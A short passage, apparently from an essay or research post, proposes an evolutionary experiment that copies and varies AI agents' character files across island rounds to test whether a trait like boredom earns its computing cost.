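The island study suggests a better test, because the description of Eko's character is a short text that can vary and be copied, like a gene. Researchers could give every agent a fixed amount of computing and a new island in each round, and score it only on assigned tasks. They would then copy the starting files of the most successful agents with small changes, while all the agents shared their notes. If the line "You get bored easily" disappeared after many rounds, boredom had not improved scores enough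 to justify the computing it used. The test would also have to include models from several companies, because Opus 4.7 explored almost as widely without the file, and editing the file would not remove a disposition that training had built into the network.
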